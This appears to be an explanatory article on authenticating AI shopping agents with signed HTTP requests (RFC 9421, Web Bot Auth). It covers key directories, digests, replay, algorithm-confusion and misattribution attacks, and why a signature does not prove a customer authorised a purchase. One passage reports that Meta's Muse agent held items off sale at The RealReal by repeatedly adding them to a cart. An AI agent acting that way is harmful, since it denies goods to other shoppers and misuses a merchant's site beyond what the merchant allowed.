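# Signed requests from AI shopping agents: how they authenticate an agent, resist replay and fall short of proving authorisation

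## Why shops need to know who is behind an automated request

A signed agent request is a web request that carries a digital signature from the company running an AI shopping agent, so that the shop can check where the request came from. Shops need this check because AI agents now browse online stores and pay for goods on people's behalf, and to a web server they look much like the older bots that copy prices, hoard stock or try out stolen cards. The signatures use HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an internet standard published in 2024. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, applies it to automated traffic of every kind, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies it to agents that shop. A signature can establish who sent a request, but it cannot by itself establish that the customer wanted the purchase.

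### The parties to a purchase

Suppose Maya needs running shoes. She tells an assistant on her phone to buy a pair in size 10, for at most $120, from shop.example. The company agent.example runs the assistant. (Both names are fictitious.)

The assistant is the *agent*. An AI model reads each page and picks the next step, such as searching for shoes, opening a product page, putting a pair in the cart, filling in the address and card details, or paying. Ordinary software then turns that step into a web request. Maya is the *customer*, the person whose money the agent spends. The company agent.example is the *operator*, which runs the agent and holds the signing key, and shop.example is the *merchant*. A payment company moves the money, and may be a card network such as Visa or Mastercard or a processor such as Stripe, which handles payments for shops. The *verifier* is whoever checks the signature,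 which may be the merchant, a payment company, or the merchant's content delivery network, a firm that filters traffic before it reaches the shop's website.

Security writers use *principal* for the party an agent acts for. With shopping agents, the word could mean the customer or the operator, and the difference matters each time it is used. Maya gave the instruction, but the agent runs on the operator's code and signs with the operator's key.

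Customers also differ in how much control they give an agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only recommends. A supervised agent carries out types of transaction that a person has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and refers exceptions back. A delegated agent makes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically. A fully autonomous agent has only high-level goals and constraints. Maya's order, with its price cap and single shop, is close to the supervised level if the agent may pay without asking her again.

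Products on sale in 2026 span this range. Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, presents a purchase for the user's final approval, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). In the same month, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without asking the cardholder before each purchase, though the cardholder can cap spending, restrict retailers or require approval. The fewer purchases a customer personally approves, the more the merchant depends on other evidence of what the customer asked for.

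### How much agents buy

Shopping by AI agents was a very small business over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, but it was growing very fast. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025, so the agents' orders equal roughly one dollar for every $2,000 of that total.

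Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that sells fraud prevention to merchants, also shows this growth. Agent orders on Forter's network from 26 to 30 November ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Forter publishes no absolute count, and the multiple is probably so large because there were few such orders a year earlier. The figure includes only orders placed by an agent, not those from shoppers who clicked through from a chatbot. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. If Stripe's agent orders were of similar size, $20 million would mean roughly 90,000 orders.

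### From blocking bots to admitting some

For a long time, shops could treat automated visitors as a nuisance and use bot filters to refuse them or set them a puzzle. That policy now loses sales. Forter warns merchants that many agents use a shop's ordinary pages as a person would, and so look like the automation that filters block. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders on its network arrived this way, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. The other 20% came through commerce protocols, in which the shop gives the agent a checkout built for software. An agent that uses the ordinary pages needs no prior arrangement with the shop, which is convenient for its operator, but the shop has to guess who is behind it.

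The guess matters because AI companies send several kinds of software to the same pages. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents, distinguishes these agents from crawlers that collect text to train models, crawlers that build a search index, and crawlers that fetch a page on demand to help a chatbot answer. A shop might reasonably block a training crawler, which copies its text and buys nothing, but still want to admit an agent buying with Maya's card.

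Merchants disagree even about agents that come to buy. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify let Muse in. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, attributed the difference to money, because retailers like Amazon want to keep human visitors, whose attention they can sell to advertisers and to whom they can pitch add-on purchases.

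Other shops have taken a middle position. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review, but that the company is also considering how outside agents could bring it new customers. Target admits agents in some cases and blocks them in others. A merchant can have good reason to restrict an agent even when it knows who operates it. Apetrei also writes that reporters found Muse could hold items off the market at The RealReal, a second-hand designer shop, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The shop then updated its bot system.

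All of these policies except a total ban require the merchant to tell one agent from another, and even a ban requires it to recognise that a visitor is an agent. Websites usually turn away crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists automated visitors by name and states which pages each may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and the file works only on visitors that have a name. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Muse had no name Amazon could list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use.

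### Why names, addresses and shared secrets fall short

The name in question is the User-Agent, a line of text that a browser or bot sends along with each request. A request from Maya's agent might begin like this:

```
GET /shoes?size=10 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: AgentExample/1.0
```

Nothing protects the third line, so anyone can write a program that sends the same words. An honest operator may also have a reason to send different ones. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, gives the example of an agent that uses the Chromium browser. The agent may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but its operator would still like shops to recognise it.

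Measurements confirm both problems. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced which visitors supplied pages to AI chatbots by matching unique markers, called canary tokens, to the User-Agent that had fetched them. Some of these visitors used a declared name of their own. But those supplying the chatbot Reka used the name of Google's crawler for some pages and that of an ordinary Chrome browser for others. Neither link was public knowledge, so a site owner who blocked every known AI crawler by name would have missed these visitors.

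Deliberate impersonation is harder to count. When at least 90% of a bot's visits came from one company's network, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) treated visits under the same name from other networks as probable fakes. It found probable fakes of 18 bots, and visits under the name of Google's crawler came from as many as 24 networks. This method can wrongly flag real visits, since a company may legitimately use a second network. It can also undercount, and the researchers suspected that their institution's filters had already removed many impostors.

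That rule relies on the other traditional signal, the IP address, the numerical address a request comes from. Addresses are harder to fake than names, but they identify a machine's connection, which is often registered to a different company from the one using the machine. Most operators rent computers from a cloud provider. The provider lists the addresses as its own, and the operator publishes some of them again as belonging to its agent. Meunier and Major observe that little ties the second list to the company actually renting the machines. An operator can buy a dedicated block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. An agent that runs on Maya's own computer raises another problem, because its requests come from the same home connection as her own.

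The remaining option is for the operator to agree a secret with each shop. This secret, called an *API key*, is a long random string that the agent includes in its requests. It is a *bearer credential*, which means that it works for anyone who holds a copy, as a gift-card code does. The agent reveals the key whenever it uses it, so every system that handles the request could leak it. The keys would also be hard to manage, because twenty operators dealing with 100,000 shops would need two million of them, and somebody must issue, store and periodically replace each one. Reusing a single key everywhere would be worse, because any shop that received it could then pose as the agent at all the others. Meunier and Major consider the approach workable only for select partnerships.

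### What a digital signature adds

A signature lets the agent prove that it has a secret without revealing it. The method needs two ingredients.

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but changing "$120" to "$121" in a long order gives a very different one. No one has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can serve as a fingerprint of the data. Anyone can compute it, though, so a hash alone is no evidence of who sent the data.

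That evidence comes from a *key pair*, two mathematically linked values that the operator generates together. The operator keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. A *digital signature* scheme then consists of two operations:

```
sign(private key, message)               → signature
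verify(public key, message, signature)   → valid or invalid
```

The signing operation usually works on a hash of the message. When agent.example signs Maya's order, shop.example checks the signature with the public key. "Valid" means that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. If a thief changes the delivery address in transit, and the signature covers the address, the result is "invalid". The signature does not hide the order, so any secrecy comes from the encrypted connection that carries it.

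Signed requests require far fewer keys than the API-key approach. Twenty operators publish twenty public keys, and each of the 100,000 shops can use them to check signatures without having dealt with any operator before. A leak at a shop doesn't let a thief sign new requests, because the shop never had the private key. But the thief may get a copy of a request that the agent has already signed, and sending that copy again unchanged is an attack known as *replay*.

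Checking a signature links a message to a public key, but the key is only a number, so the shop needs something else to link it to a company.

### Authentication, authorisation and the merchant's five questions

*Authentication* establishes who sent a message, while *authorisation* establishes that the sender is allowed to take the requested action. Either can occur without the other. A gift-card code authorises a payment without identifying anyone. A valid signature from agent.example identifies the operator but does not show whether Maya asked for shoes.

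For a merchant looking at an incoming order, the two ideas break down into five questions:

1. Did a holder of this key sign this request?
2. Which operator does the key belong to?
3. Which customer is the agent acting for?
4. Did that customer permit this purchase?
5. Should this agent be allowed to do this here?

A shop can settle by mathematics alone only whether a request was signed with a particular key. Web Bot Auth goes further, according to Meunier and Major, because a valid signature shows that the signer held a key published at a particular web address, and the verifier can recognise that address the next time. The shop still has to decide whether the agent is benign and whether the request is authorised. Their draft does not cover the authentication of human users, authorisation or delegation.

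Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, argued that a shop cannot manage fraud or disputes unless it can establish which agent placed an order, for whom, and on whose instruction. Birch welcomed the card networks' registers of approved agents but noted that registration does not prove what a customer authorised. The networks also have not settled who pays for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible, it pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of the cardholder's instructions, but did not specify who would bear the loss if an agent bought something outside those instructions.

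Such purchases can happen without a thief. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in the autumn of 2026 in which Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question. An agent that made the same kind of mistake for Maya could send shop.example an order for size 8 shoes at $180 with a valid signature.

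## How an HTTP request is signed and checked

A digital signature protects an exact text, but a web request can change slightly on its way from an agent to a shop. Under HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), the agent therefore signs a short text, the *signature base*, listing the parts of the request that matter. The agent does not send this text, so the verifier builds its own copy from the request it received. The signature is valid only if the two copies are identical.

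### Why encryption in transit is not enough

TLS, the encryption used for https addresses, stops outsiders from reading or altering Maya's order in transit. But TLS protects a single connection, and an order often crosses several. If shop.example uses a content delivery network (CDN), the agent's encrypted connection ends at the CDN, which decrypts the request, inspects it and forwards it to the shop over a second connection. Even if both connections are secure, TLS gives the shop no evidence that the request it receives is the one agent.example sent.

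Data can become corrupted between connections, as Polli and Pardue (2024) point out in *Digest Fields*, a companion standard for checking the integrity of web content. An appliance at the agent's end may also decrypt outgoing traffic to inspect it, an example Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) give in *HTTP Message Signatures*, the text of RFC 9421. In addition, TLS usually proves only the shop's identity. A client can present its own certificate, but Backman and colleagues consider this impractical in some settings, such as browsers.

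A signature avoids these problems because it sits in the request's headers, the lines of information above its content, and travels with them across every connection. It still needs TLS, because a thief who could read the traffic could copy the signature and replay the request.

RFC 9421 lets the agent sign selected parts of the request where they stand, with fixed rules for writing each part down. Signing every byte would be the simplest design, but the signature would often break in transit because HTTP allows intermediaries to reorder headers, merge repeated ones, add headers that record the route, and translate the request from one version of HTTP to another. The agent could also sign a separate document with copies of the important details, but the shop would then have to check that every copy matches the request, which is easy to get wrong.

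### Covered components

The parts that a signature protects are its *covered components*, and the signer chooses them. Some are headers, such as Content-Type, which gives the format of the content. Others are *derived components*, which the software works out from the request as a whole, and their names begin with @. Suppose Maya's agent opens the page https://shop.example/shoes?size=10. The main derived components of that request, written as they would appear in a signature base, are:

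```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /shoes
"@query": ?size=10
"@query-param";name="size": 10
"@target-uri": https://shop.example/shoes?size=10
```

The method is the type of action, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. The authority is the site the request is for. @target-uri is the whole address, and @query-param is one item from the part after the question mark. An agent would not normally sign all six, since they overlap.

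Derived components give both sides the same value even when the request has changed form. An HTTP/1.1 request names the site in a Host header, but HTTP/2 uses a different field. If the agent signed the Host header and the content delivery network translated the request, the header could disappear and the signature would fail. The derived component @authority is "shop.example" in both versions. The rules also convert the site's name to lower case and drop the standard port number. For ordinary headers, the software trims spaces from either end of each value and joins the values of repeated headers with a comma and a space.

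Backman and colleagues illustrate the effect with altered copies of one signed request. Its signature covered the method, path, authority (the site addressed) and Accept header, which lists the formats a client can handle. The signature remained valid when uncovered headers changed and when two Accept lines were merged into one. It also remained valid when a query parameter was added, because it did not cover the query. It failed when the method and authority changed, and when the two Accept lines were swapped, because HTTP treats their order as meaningful.

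Signing more of a request protects more of it but makes legitimate intermediaries more likely to break the signature. For example, a cache that reorders the items in a query invalidates a signature over @target-uri. Meunier and Major suggest @query-param as a more robust choice when only certain items matter. Agents should rarely sign the Via and Forwarded headers, which record a request's route, because proxies routinely rewrite them.

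### Signature parameters

A signature also comes with information about itself. RFC 9421 defines six parameters for this purpose:

| Parameter | What it records | Value for Maya's order |
|---|---|---|
| created | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 15:00 UTC on 27 November 2026 |
| expires | When the agent stops vouching for the signature | One minute later |
| nonce | A random value unique to this signature | A short random string |
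| keyid | Which key the verifier needs | An identifier computed from the public key |
| alg | Which signature algorithm the agent used | Ed25519 |
| tag | Which application or protocol the signature is for | Web Bot Auth |

All six signature parameters are optional in the RFC, though it recommends including `created`. The creation and expiry times and the nonce help a verifier recognise a repeated request. The tag helps the verifier find the relevant signature when a request has several, but it is not evidence of who signed, because anyone can write any tag.

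The signature parameters, including any expiry time, always form the last line of the signature base. A thief who captures Maya's order therefore cannot extend its expiry time, because the changed line would no longer match the signature.

### Maya's checkout, step by step

The agent has found a pair of shoes for $112 and is ready to order. Before signing, its request looks like this:

```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
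Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 73

{"item":"running shoes","size":10,"total":"112.00","ship_to":"12 Elm St"}
```

The last line is the body, the content the request delivers. The agent's software first computes a SHA-256 hash of the body and adds it in a Content-Digest header. It also adds Signature-Agent, a Web Bot Auth header with the web address where agent.example publishes its public keys. Then it chooses seven components for the signature to cover and builds the signature base. In the examples below, the digest, nonce, key identifier and signature are illustrative. Dots stand for omitted characters, and a backslash means the line continues below.

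```
"@method": POST
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /checkout
"@query": ?
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:mN4c...Yk8=:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query" \
  "content-type" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")\
  ;created=1795791600;expires=1795791660;nonce="Tz7b...Qe2"\
  ;keyid="Kx3v...9Qs";alg="ed25519";tag="web-bot-auth"
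```

The software adds one line for each component, in the chosen order, with the component's name in double quotes, a colon, a space and the value. The final line repeats the list of names and adds the parameters. If the list repeats a component or includes one that the request lacks, the software must stop with an error.

The lone question mark in the fourth line means the checkout address has no query. Without that line, someone could add a query to the address and the signature would still be valid.

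The agent's software now signs the whole text with the operator's private key. With Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, the result is 64 bytes long. The software adds the result to the request, which has gained four headers in all:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mN4c...Yk8=:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query" \
  "content-type" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")\
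  ;created=1795791600;expires=1795791660;nonce="Tz7b...Qe2"\
  ;keyid="Kx3v...9Qs";alg="ed25519";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Vw9p...hAQ==:
```

The Signature-Input header specifies how to build the signature base, and the same text appears as the base's last line. The Signature header holds the signature itself, encoded as letters, digits and a few symbols. One request can carry signatures from several parties, so the label sig1 shows which entries in the two headers belong together.

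### Protecting the body

No derived component includes the body, which in Maya's order contains the shoe size, the price and the delivery address. The signature protects these details only by covering the Content-Digest header, which contains a hash that matches only this body.

Suppose a thief between the two connections wants the shoes sent elsewhere. If the agent sent no Content-Digest, the thief can replace the address. If the agent sent the header but left it out of the covered components, the thief can replace the address and compute a new digest to match. Even a covered digest fails if the shop checks the signature but never hashes the body it received, because the thief can change the address and leave the header alone, and the signature still passes. Backman and colleagues therefore tell verifiers to check both the signature and the digest.

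The hash function must also withstand deliberate attack. Polli and Pardue allow older, weaker functions for detecting accidental damage, but forbid them where the sender signs the digest to prove authenticity. The digest also depends on how the sender encoded the content, including any compression. If a content delivery network changes that encoding, the old digest no longer matches, and the network would have to compute a new one and sign the request itself.

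Web Bot Auth does not require a digest of the request body. Meunier and Major explain that most automated traffic is GET requests, and that requiring a digest would force agents to buffer request bodies they could otherwise stream. That is reasonable for a crawler, whose requests usually have no body, but a shopping agent can follow the draft at checkout and still leave the price and address unsigned. A merchant that relies on the signature for those details must therefore require a signed digest.

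### How the verifier checks the request

When Maya's order arrives, shop.example goes through the following steps:

1. **Parse the headers.** The shop reads Signature-Input and Signature and pairs their entries by label. A label that appears in only one of them is an error.
2. **Select a signature.** If there are several, the shop uses its own policy to choose, for example by looking for the tag "web-bot-auth".
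3. **Find the key and the algorithm.** The shop uses keyid to find the public key and decides whether to trust that key for this purpose. The algorithm must be one it allows. If the key's own record specifies a different algorithm from the alg parameter, the check fails.
4. **Rebuild the signature base.** The shop follows the recipe in Signature-Input, but takes every value from the request it actually received.
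5. **Verify.** It runs the algorithm on the public key, the rebuilt text and the signature. The result is valid or invalid.
6. **Enforce its own rules.** The shop might require certain components, recompute the digest, reject signatures more than a minute old or refuse a nonce it has seen before.

Under RFC 9421, the shop checks for the components and parameters it requires before it looks for a key, so it doesn't fetch a key for a signature it would reject anyway. If any step fails, the whole check fails.

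Rebuilding the text exposes tampering. If someone redirected the order from /checkout to /gift-cards, the shop's third line would read `"@path": /gift-cards`, and the signature would not match. A failed check does not show which line differs, so an honest operator with failing signatures may have to compare its signature base with the shop's to find the cause.

A verifier may also be unable to check a signature, for example because the site hosting the operator's keys is down. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to record such requests as "unverified", separately from those with invalid signatures. An invalid signature is evidence that something is wrong with the request, but a verifier learns nothing about the sender from a failed key lookup.

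The content delivery network complicates the fourth step. It may forward the order to an internal address such as server7.internal.example, so the shop's server sees a different @authority from the one the agent signed. Backman and colleagues describe two remedies. The shop can configure its server to use the public name when it rebuilds the base, though a mistake in the settings could lead it to accept requests meant for another part of the system. Alternatively, the network can check the agent's signature itself, then add its own signature over the altered request for the shop to check. The shop then has to trust the network's check of the agent's signature. Meunier and Major also allow the network to send its result to the shop through another trusted channel.

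### When a request counts as covered

A valid result in step 5 is not enough for the shop to rely on the request. Backman and colleagues treat a message as "covered" by a signature only if all of these conditions hold:

- The verifier expects or allows a signature on the message.
- The message has a signature.
- The signature is valid for the identified key and algorithm.
- The key and algorithm are appropriate for the context.
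- The signature is within the expected time limits.
- It covers the expected content, including any critical components.
- The list of covered components suits the context.

Only the third condition is cryptographic. The fourth matters because a thief can remove the agent's signature from an order, change the address and sign the result with their own key. The new signature is valid, so the shop is safe only if it also checks that the key belongs to a signer it expects.

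A shop can also carry out every check and then ignore the result, because nothing in HTTP forces a server to reject a request when verification fails. Backman and colleagues suggest that this might happen after a developer suspends enforcement to track down a fault. Routine tests with valid signatures would not reveal the problem, because those orders succeed whether or not the server enforces the check. Backman and colleagues therefore advise testing with invalid signatures as well. The shop could send itself a copy of Maya's order with one character of the signature changed and confirm that the server rejects it.

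An attacker can exploit the same weakness by altering covered parts of many genuine requests so that honest agents' signatures fail. The shop may then turn off signature checking to restore sales.

### Signatures and shared-secret codes

RFC 9421 started with a list of six algorithms. Five of them, including Ed25519, use a key pair. The sixth is HMAC, which computes a short code from the message and a secret that both sides know. Backman and colleagues call both results "signatures", but they work differently:

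```
Ed25519   agent:      S = sign(private key, base)
          verifier:   verify(public key, base, S) → valid or invalid

HMAC      agent:      C = HMAC(shared secret, base)
          verifier:   compute HMAC(shared secret, base) and compare with C
```

With HMAC, the verifier checks a code by recomputing it using the same secret, so anyone who can check Maya's order can also forge one. If agent.example and shop.example shared a secret, the shop could invent an order for ten pairs of shoes and produce a correct code for it, as could a thief who broke into the shop's servers. With Ed25519, neither could forge an order, because the shop never has the private key.

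The difference matters when a customer disputes a purchase. An Ed25519 signature is evidence that someone with the operator's private key signed the order, though the key might have been stolen. An HMAC shows only that one of the two parties sharing the secret made it. Meunier and Major forbid HMAC in Web Bot Auth because, they argue, shared secrets make records hard to audit and break non-repudiation, so a signer could plausibly deny its own messages.

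HMAC can still suit two servers that belong to one company, where neither needs to prove anything to an outsider. But allowing it alongside key pairs makes an attack possible. An attacker could use the operator's public key as if it were a shared secret, compute an HMAC code over a forged order and set alg to "hmac-sha256". A verifier that relies on alg would look up the operator's key, use it to compute the HMAC code, and find that the codes match. To prevent this, the verifier must determine which algorithm goes with which key independently of the request. Backman and colleagues, who describe the attack with RSA, another key-pair algorithm, encourage applications to fix the algorithm in advance.

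### A toolkit that needs a profile

RFC 9421 describes itself as a toolkit that is "not sufficient in creating an overall security story". It does not determine which parts of a request an agent must sign, where a shop finds the key or which algorithms are acceptable. Each application has to settle these points in a *profile*, a set of rules for using the standard in one setting. Web Bot Auth is such a profile:

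| Point to settle | Rule in Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|
| Components | @authority or @target-uri, plus the signer's entry in Signature-Agent |
| Parameters | created, expires, keyid and tag, with a recommended lifetime of at most 24 hours |
| Key lookup | Get the keys from the Signature-Agent address and select one with keyid |
| Algorithms | Registered algorithms, but not HMAC |
| Error responses | The shop may answer unreadable signature headers with code 400, and should use code 403 to ask for a signature |

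Two requests can both carry valid RFC 9421 signatures but have very different protection, depending on the profile used. RFC 9421 includes a test case whose signature covers no components at all. Such a signature shows that the signer had the key, but an attacker who intercepted it could attach it to an unrelated request, so the RFC discourages the practice. The minimum in Web Bot Auth ties the signature to a site and to the address of the signer's keys. Maya's agent also signed the method, path, query, content type and digest.

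A merchant that wants the same protection from other agents can ask for it. RFC 9421 provides a response header, Accept-Signature, that lists the components and parameters the shop would like in the next request. To an agent that tried to check out with only the minimum coverage, shop.example could return code 403 and this header:

```
Accept-Signature: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query" \
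  "content-type" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")\
  ;created;expires;keyid="Kx3v...9Qs";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

An agent that supports the feature signs its next attempt as requested. But the RFC lets the agent ignore a request that does not fit its own application's rules, and the shop must then either accept the weaker signature or lose the sale.

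## How a signing key is tied to the company that runs the agent

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed Maya's order. Web Bot Auth links that key to a company through a web address. The company publishes its public keys at an address it controls and names that address in each signed request so the shop can fetch the keys. The shop still needs to know which company controls the address.

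### From a Cloudflare proposal to an IETF draft

Meunier (2025), who works at the content delivery network Cloudflare, announced the first two drafts on a mailing list on 15 April 2025. One described how crawlers could sign their requests, and the other how they could publish their keys. A reader asked why the drafts did not use DPoP, an existing standard for proving that a client holds a key. Meunier replied that DPoP could also work, but nobody had settled which parts of a request a bot should sign, and HTTP Message Signatures already had rules for turning those parts into text.

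Cloudflare presented the idea to a wider audience a month later in *Forget IPs* (2025). It also proposed an alternative in which the bot presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Cloudflare prioritised signatures because website owners find it easier to handle extra headers than to upgrade their encryption software. OpenAI was already signing every request from Operator, its browsing agent. By October 2025, Vercel, Shopify and Visa had also implemented the protocol, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

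The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, formed the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025, according to its *WG Action* (2025). The request to form the group, *Web Bot Auth*, had left out most uses by AI agents as "more uncertain and complex". The approved charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, includes agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating those users, rating the reputation of bots, and authenticating access to interfaces meant only for software. The last exclusion may leave out the special checkouts that some shops build for agents.

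The group planned to submit a specification for approval in April 2026 but did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September. That version, the latest known, expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it, and its rules may change before it becomes a standard.

### How the shop finds the key

Maya's order arrived with the address `https://agent.example` in its Signature-Agent header and the key identifier `Kx3v...9Qs` in its keyid parameter. If shop.example has not dealt with this agent before, it requests the operator's *key directory*, a published list of public keys:

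```
GET /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.example
```

The main parts of the reply might look like this, with illustrative values:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Cache-Control: max-age=86400

{"keys": [{
  "kid": "Kx3v...9Qs",
  "x": "p7Rd...w0M",
  "nbf": 1793491200, "exp": 1798761600,
  "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519"
}]}
```

In this entry, x is the public key, and nbf and exp are the dates between which it is valid, here 1 November 2026 and 1 January 2027. The shop picks the entry whose kid matches the keyid in the request. Both are the key's *thumbprint*, a hash of the public key, so the shop can recompute the value instead of trusting the operator's label. The Cache-Control line lets the shop reuse its copy for 86,400 seconds (24 hours) before fetching it again.

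Before the fetch, the Signature-Agent header is only a claim, because anyone can write agent.example in it. Meunier and Major forbid verifiers from basing any policy on the address until they have found a key there that verifies the request. The shop can then log the address, limit its traffic, admit it or block it, as it does with IP addresses today.

Fetching an address that a stranger has chosen is itself risky. An attacker could make the shop's server send requests to a machine inside the shop's private network by giving that machine's address, or could give the address of a site that returns an enormous file. Verifiers should refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch.

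### Why a well-known address says more

The Signature-Agent header can point to keys in three ways, which the agent selects with a type parameter:

| Type | What the header contains | Where the keys are | What the shop can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| directory (the default) | A site, such as https://agent.example | At the fixed path shown above | The address and the domain |
| jwks_uri | The full address of a key file | In that file | The address |
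| cimd | The address of a document describing the agent | In the document, or in a file it links to | The address |

The last column differs because TLS authenticates the site that serves a file but not the person who put it there. Suppose files.example lets customers upload documents. Bob uploads a key file to files.example/bob/keys.json and signs requests with the matching private key. The signatures are valid and files.example did serve the key, but the company behind files.example does not run Bob's agent.

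Someone who doesn't run a domain should not be able to publish a key at its default path. That path begins with /.well-known/, a prefix that an internet standard reserves for purposes like this, so the domain's operator is responsible for what appears there. A shop that finds a key at such an address can connect the agent to other information about the domain, such as a robots.txt rule that names its crawler. If the shop only needs to limit traffic, set access rules or sort logs, the key can be at any stable address.

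The shop must drop any query from the address before recording it as an identifier. Otherwise Bob could add ?1, ?2 and so on to the address of one key file and appear to be a new agent each time.

### Misattribution when a shop looks up keys by keyid alone

If a shop keeps copies of many operators' keys and files them by keyid, an attacker can sign with their own key and pass as someone else. This can happen even though no two keys should share a thumbprint.

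Suppose Mallory controls mallory.example and publishes a key there with the identifier `Rm8q...4Td`. The attack takes two requests:

1. Mallory sends shop.example an ordinary signed request that names mallory.example. The shop fetches Mallory's key and files it under `Rm8q...4Td`.
2. Mallory signs a second request with the same key, but writes `https://agent.example` in the Signature-Agent header. The shop finds `Rm8q...4Td` in its files, so it does not fetch anything. The signature is valid, and the shop records the request as coming from agent.example.

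The signature covers the Signature-Agent header, but this does not prevent the attack, because Mallory wrote the false address before signing. The shop never fetches agent.example's directory, so agent.example cannot detect the attack or stop it by replacing or removing keys there.

Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up the address and the key together:

```
Unsafe:  Rm8q...4Td                     → Mallory's public key
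Safe:    (mallory.example, Rm8q...4Td)  → Mallory's public key
```

The safe entry would contain the directory's full address, which is shortened here. With the safe version, the shop searches for the pair (agent.example, `Rm8q...4Td`) and finds nothing. It can then fetch agent.example's directory, which does not contain Mallory's key. The shop may still conclude that the holder of key `Rm8q...4Td` signed the request, but it must not attribute the request to agent.example.

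### Replacing keys and dealing with theft

Operators should replace their keys from time to time. To do so without interruption, agent.example adds the new key to its directory before using it, keeps the old one there until its expiry date and then removes it. The address stays the same when the keyid changes, so shops still recognise the operator. A shop that knows an agent only by its thumbprint cannot connect the new key to the old one.

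Removing a key from the directory is also the only remedy when someone steals it. Web Bot Auth has no *revocation*, meaning a way to notify verifiers that a key is no longer valid. Each verifier detects the removal when it next refreshes its copy of the directory.

Suppose a thief copies agent.example's private key at 08:00 on a Monday. The operator discovers the theft at 10:00 and removes the key immediately. How long the thief can continue depends on when the shop last fetched the directory and how long it may keep its copy:

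| Cache lifetime | Last fetch before removal | Copy expires | Key works after removal | Thief's total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 09:00 Monday | 09:00 Tuesday | 23 hours | 25 hours |
| 5 minutes | 09:58 Monday | 10:03 Monday | 3 minutes | 2 hours 3 minutes |

With a 24-hour cache, a shop that fetched the directory just before 10:00 could keep accepting the key for almost a full day after its removal. Other shops' copies expire at other times, so the thief could move to whichever shops still accept the key. With a five-minute cache, nearly all of the time the thief can use the key falls in the two hours before anyone noticed.

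Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that takes effect faster than a directory refresh. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use an intercepted signature, but they do little against a thief who has the private key and can sign new requests with new dates.

### What a failed lookup or a missing signature shows

If the shop fetches the directory and the key is absent, the new list replaces the old one and the key stops working. If the directory doesn't load, the shop can't tell whether the key has been removed, and Meunier and Major forbid it to discard its stored copy because of the failed load. Otherwise a brief fault at agent.example would cut off its agents everywhere.

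If a shop keeps using an old copy of the key directory while the directory is unreachable, a thief who could also knock the directory offline would keep a stolen key working for longer.

Failure to fetch an operator's key directory is not evidence for or against the sender. When a directory goes down, every shop without a usable copy is unable to verify that operator's requests, and a merchant might mistake the cluster of failures for an attack.

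Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person, an honest bot or an impostor. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives shops no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. An impostor therefore does not need to forge agent.example's signature if the shop also accepts unsigned orders from what looks like an ordinary browser.

### Directories for operators without a website

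A large company can easily publish a file on its own domain. A lone developer whose agent runs on a home computer may have no stable website. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, proposes that a specialist host publish keys for many such operators. (Singh's own project, Airlock Protocol, builds software for this.) Singh compares three arrangements:

| | Self-published | Platform-hosted | Hosted directory |
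|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the public keys | Operator | Cloud or agent platform | Directory host |
| Who holds the private keys | Operator | Platform | Operator |
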